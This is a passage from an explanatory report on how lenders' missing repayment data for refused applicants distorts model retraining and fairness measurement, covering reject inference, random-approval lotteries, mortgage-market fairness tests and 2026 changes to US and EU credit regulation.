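Valdrighi and colleagues propose including refused applicants when retraining the model. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment. It calculates the model's average error at both ends of that range and trains the model to minimize a smoothed version of the larger error. Training still uses the real outcomes of approved applicants.

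To set the ranges, the lender has to assume a limit on how much the chance of repayment differs between similar people. Suppose borrowers who score 60 repay 70% of the time, and each point of score can change that chance by at most one percentage point. Refused applicants who score 50 must then have a 60% to 80% chance of repaying. The ranges narrow as the lender sees how more kinds of borrower repay.

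Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, if retraining on full data would converge to a stable model, their method eventually stays within a certain distance of that model. The distance is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people and can set narrower ranges for them. They don't prove that the method settles on a single model.

A lender can have nearly the right model and still make the wrong decisions. If the lender with two kinds of applicant knew nothing about those it refused, it would have to assume that their chance of repaying could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The paper's formula would then set θ to about 0.1. This is very near the correct value of zero, but the common kind would score 47% and the lender would still refuse them all. If it knew that each of them had at least a 12% chance of repaying, the method would set θ to zero and the lender would approve everyone.

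The paper tests the method on a simulated lender that retrains 400 times, using the 2003 credit scores for Black and white people. In each round, scores rise for people who are more likely than not to repay and fall for others, by an amount that depends on the model's prediction. The lender also tries to keep the average prediction similar for the two groups.

The worst-case method ended with almost the same average error as a lender that could see every outcome, and came closer to that lender's stable model than any alternative. Retraining on approved applicants alone did worse, and adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator performed very poorly, probably because of the lender's strict cut-off. The test used demographic parity as its fairness measure, so it doesn't show how the gap in true positive rates would have changed.

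The lender in the main experiment knew the limit on how quickly the chance of repayment could change. A real lender with a strict cut-off can't learn this limit from its borrowers, because the chance of repayment could change abruptly just below the cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts or approving some applicants at random. In one test, they estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly approved applicants. The estimate was nearly twice the true figure, but the average error of the resulting model rose by only 0.001. A lender may therefore need to approve a few applicants at random even when it uses a method designed for missing outcomes.

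### Shut out without anyone noticing

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) show in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* why a lender might not notice that its model is wrongly refusing a whole group. They use "censoring" to mean that a system refuses everyone with certain characteristics in every round, so it never learns how any of them would have behaved.

They simulated a lender whose first training data included no one from a particular group who had repaid. The group made up 15% of applicants. After 12 rounds of lending and retraining, the lender still hadn't approved anyone from the group. The area under the ROC curve was 0.811 on the data the lender had collected, but 0.660 on a representative sample of applicants. A lender that started with representative data scored lower on its own data (0.795) but higher on the representative sample (0.756), so comparing the lenders on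 their own data would have favored the one that excluded the group.

Biased starting data are only one possible cause. A lender may have less reliable information about some people, such as those with short credit histories. It may temporarily tighten its standards in a recession and then retrain on the narrower set of borrowers. Or a group's circumstances may change in ways that make its members look riskier than they are. In the simulation of tighter standards, a single change at the start excluded the group permanently, and the measured figure was 0.790 when the true figure was 0.638.

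Chien and colleagues stress that permanent refusal isn't always a mistake, because some of these people really would default. But the lender can't tell which ones. Around 26 million Americans are "credit invisible", meaning they have no credit record, and refusing them loans also stops them from building one.

Policing has a similar loop, although there the harm comes from excess attention. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with one officer and two areas. Each day, the officer visits one area, chosen with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds goes into the records and makes another visit to that area more likely.

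If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, this process eventually sends officers only to the second area. The area with slightly more crime gains records slightly faster, which brings more visits and so more records. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on the records the police started with and on luck, so the system never detects that the rates are equal.

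Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. One area had 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug crime, but the model ended up sending it 100% of the police. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Their correction discards some of the records. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find there and only 10% of those they find in the other area. This cancels out the effect of the extra visits, and in the simulations the model approached the correct split. The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas, and it requires them to keep visiting both. A lender with a strict cut-off never lends to people below it, so it has no repayment records for them to adjust.

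### Giving every applicant some chance

A lender can get such records by approving some of the people it would otherwise refuse. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a lender may never find the best policy without doing this.

In one simulation, a new bank knows people's credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. It wants to lend to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. The bank begins with a cautious cut-off score, trains a model on the borrowers it approves, and then uses that model to make its decisions. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model was practically useless however many loans the bank had made, because a model trained only on people with high scores predicts poorly for anyone else.

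Starting with a lower cut-off helped in the simulation. But a real bank can't know in advance how low the cut-off needs to be, and any cut-off leaves some people untested. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that repeated retraining may not solve this. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If such a model correctly predicts whether each past borrower repaid, the lender will keep refusing everyone it refused before.

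They recommend giving everyone some chance of approval, even if it is small. The lender can approve everyone it expects to repay and hold a lottery for the rest. It could instead approve every fiftieth applicant it would otherwise refuse, provided that the order of applications is unrelated to risk.

The lender must also give the lottery's winners enough weight when it retrains. Suppose the lender with two kinds of applicant approves a random 2% of the common kind. If it adds them to its data without extra weight, it will have 18 of them for every 100 of the rare kind. The model's predictions will settle at about 85% for the rare kind and 15% for the common kind, and the lender will keep refusing the common kind. But if each winner counts as 50 people, because each had a 1 in 50 chance of approval, the data will have the right proportions again. Retraining will then set θ to zero, and the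 lender will approve everyone.

Reweighting is safer with a lottery than with a lender's ordinary records, because the lender sets the odds and nothing else about the applicants affects who wins. With ordinary records, something unrecorded, such as the broker in the earlier example, may have influenced who got a loan.

Chien and colleagues found that random approval helped, but slowly. In each round, they had the lender approve a random 1% of the people it would otherwise have refused. After 12 rounds, in one typical setting, it approved 15% of the excluded group, compared with none without random approval and 59% for a lender that had never excluded anyone. The true area under the ROC curve rose from 0.671 to 0.738, compared with 0.777 for the lender that had started with representative data.

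A small group could wait much longer. If a lender refuses 100 people per round, only one of them belongs to the excluded group, and the lottery approves 1% of refusals, the lender will need 100 rounds on average to approve one member. It would learn very little from one loan. Chien and colleagues also tried a lottery that favours people with the lowest scores, since ordinary retraining is least likely to reach them. It worked better in some settings, but in two others it did almost nothing for the excluded group.

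Lenders can also tell refused applicants what they could change to qualify, which raised the group's approval rate to 42% in the same setting. This works best when the changes make people more likely to repay. When applicants could improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the true area under the curve rose only from 0.697 to 0.707, while the lottery raised it to 0.763.

### Limiting the losses

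Lending at random costs money, and researchers have proposed different ways to limit the cost. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, suggest approving everyone for a short time at the start. This treats the groups equally because every group's true and false positive rates are 100%. The lender then uses the results to rule out policies that seem unfair, and keeps learning with the rest. The main proof covers equal false positive rates, and the same reasoning works for equal false negative rates, which equality of opportunity requires.

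The number of applicants in the initial phase is roughly proportional to the square root of the total. The number of extra mistakes compared with the best fair policy grows at about the same rate. Ignoring constants, that means around 100 extra mistakes for 10,000 applicants and 1,000 for a million, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%. The permitted gap between groups also shrinks, but more slowly. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better trade-off between mistakes and fairness in every case. The constants can be large, though, so the result is a better guide to how mistakes grow than to how many a particular lender would make.

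Approving everyone, even briefly, could ruin a lender whose applicants mostly default. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, instead limit the share of bad loans in every round. Their method separates the types of applicants that the lender has enough data about from those that it doesn't. The lender follows a strict limit for the familiar types, which leaves room for riskier loans to the others.

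Suppose the limit on bad loans is 15% overall and 7.5% for familiar applicants. For every 1,000 loans to familiar applicants, the lender can make 88 experimental ones. Even if all 88 borrowers default, at most 163 of the 1,088 loans will be bad, or about 15%. The lender can also give groups that are scarce in its data a larger share of the experimental loans.

Keswani and colleagues tested this on census-style data about 251,000 people in California. The data didn't include loans, so an income above $50,000 stood in for repayment. The lender earned $200 on each approved applicant who repaid and lost $500 on each who didn't. The test began with biased data and ran for 40 rounds.

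| Method | Average revenue per round | Bad loans among those approved | Gap in true positive rates, Black and white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on approved applicants, with fairness rule | $71,100 | 14% | 11 points |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | $44,900 | 12% | 9 points |
| Keswani and colleagues, no fairness rules | $71,500 | 15% | 8 points |
| Keswani and colleagues, with fairness rules | $74,100 | 15% | 6 points |
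| Train on a representative sample with all outcomes | $75,700 | 14% | 12 points |

Experimenting within a limit didn't reduce this lender's revenue overall, because what it learned made up for the bad loans. But results varied a lot between runs, and apart from the much lower revenue in the second row, most of the differences in revenue and in the gap could be due to chance. The model in the last row had all the outcomes it needed and still had the largest gap, so complete data alone don't produce equal true positive rates.

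On a smaller set of German credit records, the method of Kilbertus and colleagues earned $9,700 per round, against $8,800 for the limited version with fairness rules. But 24% of its approvals were bad, compared with 11% for the limited version. Retraining on approved applicants with a fairness rule did about as well as the limited version, and both had a gap of six points between men and women.

### What a 2% sample would reveal

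A lender that only wants to measure its error rates doesn't need these algorithms. It can approve a random 2% of the people it would otherwise refuse, on its usual terms, and count how many repay.

In the two-group example, the lender's records are consistent with any true positive rate from 47% to 100% in either group. The actual rates are 82% for group A, where 20% of refused applicants would repay, and 60% for group B, where 60% of refused applicants would repay.

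The table shows what the lender would learn if the sample repaid at exactly those rates. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in the sample.

| Applicants per group | Refused applicants sampled per group | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B | Extra defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 62% to 97% | 51% to 77% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 76% to 88% | 56% to 64% | 120 |
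| 100,000 | 1,000 | 80% to 84% | 59% to 61% | 1,200 |

With 1,000 applicants per group, the ranges overlap and the lender can't be confident that there is a gap. With 10,000 it can, and with 100,000 it can estimate the gap at 20 to 24 points. The false positive rates also become clearer with more applicants. With 100,000 per group, they would be about 11% for group A and 19% to 21% for group B.

The sample increases the number of loans by 2% and the number of defaults by 12%. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses 8% of its profit from these applicants during the experiment. Both samples lose money, because even the people sampled from group B repay less often than the 80% the lender needs to break even.

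Precision depends on the number of people sampled, not on the percentage of refusals they make up. The largest lender could therefore sample only 0.2% of its refusals, which is 100 people per group. This would give it the ranges in the middle row and cost 0.8% of its profit. A small lender can't make this saving, but it could run the experiment for several years or pool results with lenders that have similar policies.

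These figures assume that everyone in the sample accepts the loan. Some will have borrowed elsewhere by the time the offer arrives, and those who still want the money may be worse risks. The lender also has to stop its staff from overriding the draw. If loan officers turned away the winners they distrusted, the sample would have the same flaw as the original records.

### Lenders that have tried it

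Some lenders have already made loans at random. About two-thirds of Monedo's random loans in Spain went bad, compared with 39% of its usual ones, so a lender with similar applicants would lose a lot of money on a large random sample.

Other trials have followed what happened to the borrowers. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% a year. They randomly chose some of 787 narrowly rejected applicants for the lender's loan officers to reconsider. Six to twelve months later, people in the chosen group were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more stress. Some evidence suggested that the loans were profitable. The results may not hold for applicants far below the lender's cut-off.

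Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) studied a broader group in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*. A digital lender in Nigeria approved applicants at random, regardless of their credit scores. After an average of three months, people who had been approved reported substantially greater well-being. They found no significant effect on other measures of welfare, and ruled out large short-term increases or decreases in income and spending.

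Neither trial suggests that the loans generally harm marginal borrowers. But both report averages, which can hide serious harm to the minority who default, and a few months may be too short to see the effects of a damaged credit record.

### Harm to borrowers and unequal treatment

Losing money is the easiest objection to answer, since the lender can choose how much to spend. Harm to borrowers is more troubling because the experiment mainly benefits other people. Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On those figures, being in the sample would lower scores by an average of 105 points for people from group A and 15 points for people from group B.

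Chien and colleagues add that people may take approval as a sign that the lender believes they can afford the loan. Someone who would have hesitated might then borrow and default. A lottery that favours the lowest scorers makes this worse, because it gives the most loans to the people most likely to be hurt by them.

A lender could tell the winners that they didn't meet its normal standard and that people like them often default. It could also offer smaller loans, or agree not to report missed payments to credit bureaus. These steps would protect borrowers, but they would also change what the experiment measures. A smaller loan is easier to repay, and people may try less hard to repay if a default has no consequences, as Karlan and Zinman's earlier experiment suggests.

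The lender could instead exclude from random lending the people its model rates as almost certain to default. It wouldn't learn how many of them would have repaid, but if the excluded group is small, the model's true error rates can't be far from the estimates. This seems a reasonable compromise for an audit, but it is less suitable for retraining, because a group that the model wrongly rates as almost certain to default would continue to be denied loans.

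The remaining objection is that a lottery treats identical applicants differently, since it may give a loan to only one of two people with the same file. Chien and colleagues note that this may be acceptable in lending but could violate the constitutional right to equal treatment in American criminal justice. A lottery also makes decisions harder to explain to the people who lose.

In lending, this objection seems weaker than the one about harm. The lottery gives some refused applicants an extra chance and takes nothing from anyone the lender would have approved. Everyone in it has the same odds, whereas under a strict cut-off someone who scores 620 gets a loan and someone who scores 619 has no chance of one. Hardt and colleagues found that satisfying equalised odds can require random decisions, so a person who supports that measure can hardly reject randomness on principle. Releasing defendants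 by lottery is different, because a released defendant can injure someone who never agreed to take part.

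## What can lenders and regulators measure instead?

Few lenders will approve applicants at random, so most fairness checks have to use ordinary records. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) applies six measures to that market and reports conflicting answers about whether lenders treat Black applicants fairly.

Elzayn and colleagues combined two sets of records. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American lenders report most mortgage applications to the government, including the applicant's race and the lender's decision, but not whether the borrower repaid. A commercial dataset called McDash tracks repayment for about two-thirds of mortgages but doesn't record race. The researchers kept 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 that lenders had approved or refused. They also matched 39.3 million loans to their repayment histories,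 and counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

By that definition, 8.3% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 2.3% of white borrowers. Lenders also refused Black applicants more often. The table lists each measure's requirements and results.

| Measure | Repayment records needed | Result for Black applicants, compared with white applicants |
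|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates (demographic parity) | None | Refused more often |
| Refusal rates among similar applicants (conditional parity) | None | Refused more often, but the size of the gap depends on the method |
| Default rates among borrowers (predictive parity) | All borrowers | Defaulted more often |
| Default rates at the margin | Borrowers who only just qualified | Defaulted more often, which suggests slightly lower lending standards |
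| Equalised odds, approximated | Borrowers who applied more than once | Good borrowers refused more often; little difference among defaulters |
| Representativeness | Enough borrowers to train a model | Slightly over-represented among approved applicants |

### Comparing decisions

The gap in refusal rates is the easiest of these measures to calculate, since it needs only the lender's decisions and each applicant's group. The gap between Black and white applicants was fairly steady until 2016 and then narrowed. But refusal rates don't show which applicants would have repaid.

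Conditional parity compares applicants with similar records. It requires P(D = 0 | X = x, A = a) = P(D = 0 | X = x, A = b), where X is the information the analyst chooses to hold constant. Elzayn and colleagues tried several versions of X. The shortest contained income, loan amount, loan purpose and whether there was a co-applicant. Longer versions added credit score, loan length, and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Some also included the county where the property was, or the recommendation of the automated underwriting software that many lenders use.

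Every version showed lenders refusing Black applicants more often than similar white applicants. But the largest estimated gap was more than six times the smallest, and the gap generally shrank as the list grew.

That pattern has two possible explanations. Lenders may have ignored race and used legitimate information that the shorter lists left out, in which case the shorter lists made fair lenders look biased. Or some of the added information may itself have been a way of treating Black applicants worse, in which case including it hid discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a district where most residents belong to group B. Within each district it treats both groups alike, so an analyst who holds location constant will find no gap, even though refusing a home loan because of the neighbourhood is generally illegal redlining.

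Mougan Navarro's "equal treatment" test also needs no repayment records, but it examines how the model calculates each score. Attribution methods divide a person's score into the points that each piece of information added or subtracted. Suppose the average score is 600. A typical applicant from group A scores 620 because her income adds 40 points and her debts subtract 20. A typical applicant from group B scores 620 because his income subtracts 20 points and his low debts add 40. The groups have the same average score, but income and debt contribute to it differently.

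To detect this, the analyst trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from these contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, treatment is unequal. The contributions add up to the score, so passing the test means that both groups also have the same distribution of scores. The test is therefore stricter than demographic parity and open to the same objections. It is probably more useful for finding which information produces a gap than for deciding whether the gap is unfair.

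### Why average default rates mislead

A low default rate in one group might be a sign that lenders discriminate against it, but this inference fails if the groups have different spreads of risk. The inference assumes that if a lender demands more of group B than of group A, the people it approves from group B should be unusually safe borrowers. By that reasoning, mortgage default rates of 8.3% for Black borrowers and 2.3% for the comparison group would mean that lenders had favoured Black applicants.

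Suppose these are the safest applicants in each group, and everyone else is riskier.

| Chance of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 200 |
| 6% | 200 | 300 |
| 10% | 200 | 500 |

Suppose a lender approves everyone with at most a 10% chance of default. Of its 1,000 borrowers in each group, 44 default in group A (4.4%) and 72 in group B (7.2%). The default rates make the lender look easier on group B, even though it applied the same standard to both.

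Now suppose a prejudiced lender accepts applicants with up to a 10% risk of default from group A, but only up to 6% from group B. Its default rate in group A is still 4.4%. In group B, 22 of 500 borrowers default, which is also 4.4%. Predictive parity holds exactly, even though the lender rejected 500 people in group B whom it would have approved if they had been in group A.

An average includes many borrowers who were never close to being refused, so it depends on how safe those borrowers are as well as on the lender's cutoff for approval. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

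### Borrowers who only just qualified

The marginal outcome test avoids the problem by comparing only the riskiest people the lender approved in each group, so it needs no outcomes for refused applicants. It goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the 1950s. In the example, the even-handed lender's marginal borrowers default 10% of the time in both groups. The prejudiced lender's marginal borrowers default 10% of the time in group A and 6% in group B, which shows that the lender held group B to a higher standard.

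Marginal borrowers are hard to identify. Under American guidelines, bank examiners are to pick out marginal applications "judgmentally". Credit scores aren't a reliable guide. Elzayn and colleagues found that at every score, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. A machine-learning model that used much more information, but not race, similarly underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

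Elzayn and colleagues instead looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender and received both an approval and a refusal. The government data have no personal identifiers, so they used a clustering algorithm to group applications that probably came from the same person. They could check the groups because nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. If the algorithm had paired strangers, most pairs with two approvals would have led to two loans. They estimate that more than 92% of the groups contained applications from only one person.

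Among these borrowers, Black and Hispanic people defaulted more often than white people. Taken at face value, this means that lenders held Black and Hispanic applicants to a slightly lower standard. For Black borrowers, the result held in all but one of the states with enough data. Elzayn and colleagues leave the cause open. Lenders may have tried to lend to more minority applicants, or their models may underestimate these applicants' risk. Lenders may also consider other things besides default that affect how profitable a loan is.

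Their version of the test also treats lenders as if they shared one cut-off. Suppose the people in the table apply to two lenders that each use the same cut-off for both groups. One accepts a risk of at most 2%, and the other accepts up to 10%. Everyone with a 6% or 10% risk gets one approval and one refusal. Among these people, 8% of group A (32 of 400) and 8.5% of group B (68 of 800) default. The default rates differ even though neither lender treated the groups differently, so some of the original problem has returned.

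A lender with an automated scorecard could avoid this by comparing each group's default rate among borrowers just above its cut-off. If those in group B default less often, the score underrates them and the lender is in effect holding them to a higher standard.

Even a perfect marginal test wouldn't measure how many mistakes a lender makes. Suppose the even-handed lender also refused 250 people from group A and 1,000 from group B who each had a 20% chance of default. Of these, 200 in group A and 800 in group B would have repaid. The lender's true positive rate would be 83% in group A (956 of 1,156) and 54% in group B (928 of 1,728), even though it used the same cut-off for both.

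### People who applied more than once

The stated purpose of American credit law is to make credit available to "all creditworthy applicants". Elzayn and colleagues argue that equality of opportunity fits this purpose if a creditworthy applicant is one who doesn't default. But they call the measure "generally infeasible" to compute because of selective labels.

People who apply to several lenders can partly reveal the outcomes that refusals hide. If one lender refuses someone and another approves the same application, the second lender's records show whether the first made a mistake. Elzayn and colleagues studied people who had filed at least two nearly identical applications and then borrowed. They separated those who repaid from those who defaulted and counted how many in each group had been approved by every lender they tried.

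Among people who repaid loans made from 2018 to 2021, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved. Their rate was closer to that of white defaulters than to that of white applicants who repaid. Among defaulters, about 15% of each group had every application approved. Approvals therefore violated equality of opportunity, but from 2019 they roughly satisfied the other half of equalised odds, which Elzayn and colleagues call "equality of goodwill". The racial gaps among repayers and among defaulters both shrank over the period.

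This is unusually direct evidence about false negatives, since it comes from real loans to people whom another lender had refused. It relies on the assumption that a person's chance of default doesn't depend on which lender makes the loan, which could be wrong if the two lenders offered very different terms.

The main gap in the evidence is that the comparison leaves out people whom every lender refused, because they never borrowed. In this invented example, 100 people in each group would repay a mortgage, and all of them apply to the same two lenders.

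| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both lenders approve | 60 | 45 |
| One lender approves | 20 | 15 |
| Neither approves | 20 | 40 |
| Approved by both, as a share of those who borrow | 60 / 80 = 75% | 45 / 60 = 75% |
| Able to get a loan | 80% | 60% |

The method would find no gap, even though people in group B are twice as likely to be left without a mortgage. The real six-point gap could likewise be smaller or larger than the gap in how lenders treat all creditworthy applicants.

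The method also depends on lenders disagreeing. If both used the same scorecard, they would approve and refuse the same people, and everyone who borrowed would have two approvals. The measured rate would be 100% in each group, as it is when a lender checks only the applicants it approved. Many mortgage lenders already consult the same underwriting software, so they may disagree less often.

People who apply twice aren't typical applicants, either. About 85% of the defaulters in the comparison had been refused at least once, probably because people who are approved the first time have little reason to apply again. The six-point figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the difference in an ordinary applicant's chance of approval.

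Most individual lenders couldn't repeat this exercise, because they don't know what other lenders decided. A regulator with records from the whole market could.

### When the measures disagree

The sixth measure, representativeness, compares the applicants lenders approved with the safest applicants. Elzayn and colleagues trained a model on earlier borrowers and used it to rank all applicants by risk. They then selected the safest applicants, matching the number lenders had approved, and compared the racial make-up of the two groups. Black applicants made up a slightly larger share of those approved than of those the model ranked safest. This comparison relies on the model being right about people who never got a loan, which is the assumption behind most reject inference.

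To interpret the six results, Elzayn and colleagues worked out what they would be if every lender judged applicants only by their risk of default and used one cut-off. Such lenders would pass the marginal outcome test but generally fail the other measures. Real lenders failed the marginal test and roughly passed the part of equalised odds that concerns defaulters, so either they weren't following that rule or they were misjudging the risks.

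The measures also ranked states differently. States with larger gaps in refusal rates tended to look better for Black applicants on the marginal test and on representativeness. No state was among the ten best or the ten worst on all six measures.

Elzayn and colleagues seem right to conclude that Black Americans have systematically worse outcomes in this market, but that the data can't settle whether lenders' decisions are to blame. The evidence on repeat applicants comes closest of the six to what equality of opportunity requires, and it points to a real disadvantage. But it covers a small, unusual group, and a lender with a single cut-off for everyone could produce the same gap.

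None of the measures covers interest rates or people who never apply. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that minority applicants may receive less help with their applications, and that lenders may discourage some of them from applying.

### American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that now include race, sex, religion and age. From 1977, people could bring two kinds of claim under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that harms one group more than others without a legitimate justification. A minimum loan size might have a disparate impact if it excluded buyers in cheaper neighbourhoods.

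The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, withdrew its support for disparate-impact claims in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's older name for disparate impact. It is still illegal for a lender to use a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

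Claims of disparate impact and disparate treatment can both begin with data on lending decisions alone. A disparate-impact claim starts with a gap in approval rates. Repayment records become relevant when the lender defends its policy as a good predictor of default, but it usually has them only for its borrowers. A statistical claim of disparate treatment compares decisions for similar applicants, as conditional parity does.

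The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Elzayn and colleagues cite, argues that a test for disparate treatment should hold constant everything that plausibly influenced the lender, while a test for disparate impact should hold constant only what the lender had a good business reason to consider. On that view, the CFPB's change favours the longer lists of controls, which produced smaller gaps in the mortgage data.

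Regulation B also requires a lender that uses age in a scoring system to confirm regularly that the system still predicts risk. The CFPB suggests calculating the delinquency rate in each band of scores in the loan portfolio, or checking whether recent applicants differ from those used to validate the system. The delinquency check covers only people who got loans, and the guidance on revalidation doesn't call for estimates of how refused applicants would have repaid.

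The best-known numerical test comes from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, which treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. Elzayn and colleagues applied this rule of thumb to mortgages and found that Black applicants' approval rate had recently stayed above four-fifths of white applicants' rate.

The four-fifths rule is calculated from decisions alone, so it can give the opposite result from a test based on error rates. The lender in the earlier example that approved 70% of group a and 55% of group b satisfied equalised odds, but it would fail the four-fifths rule because 55 / 70 is 79%, which is below 80%. The lender in the two-group example, which approved half of each group, would pass with a ratio of 100% despite the 22-point gap in its true positive rates.

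The new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, though courts may not agree with the CFPB, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the new version (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described a civil rights group's case as the second against the change.

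Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, but the act covers mortgages, not credit cards or car loans. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

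Some of the data needed for these comparisons will also be harder to get. In May 2026, the bureau cut back a separate programme that collects small-business lending data. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* web page, lenders will no longer have to report prices or their reasons for refusing applications. Without those reasons, outsiders will find it harder to tell which refused businesses resembled approved ones.

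### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. A private lender's existing system will be exempt after that date unless its design changes significantly. Lenders and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a significant change.

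*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* will also require lenders to assess a high-risk credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, but European law tightly restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendment lets lenders use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if the permitted storage period ends. The permission covers companies that use a high-risk system as well as those that build it, but it doesn't itself oblige users to check for bias.

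Companies that build these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* emphasizes "feedback loops", in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A lender that retrains its model on the loans the model approved has this kind of loop. If a system keeps learning while in use, the Act also requires its builder to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into it.

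The Act doesn't require equal error rates or name any other fairness measure, so a lender could begin looking for bias with approval rates alone. But the Act does require training and testing data to be sufficiently representative of the people the lender will use the system on. Those people include everyone who applies, while the lender's repayment records cover only those who received loans. The lender can't tell from approval rates whether the difference between these groups matters. It would need some evidence about people it would otherwise refuse, either from lending to a random sample of applicants or from other lenders' records.
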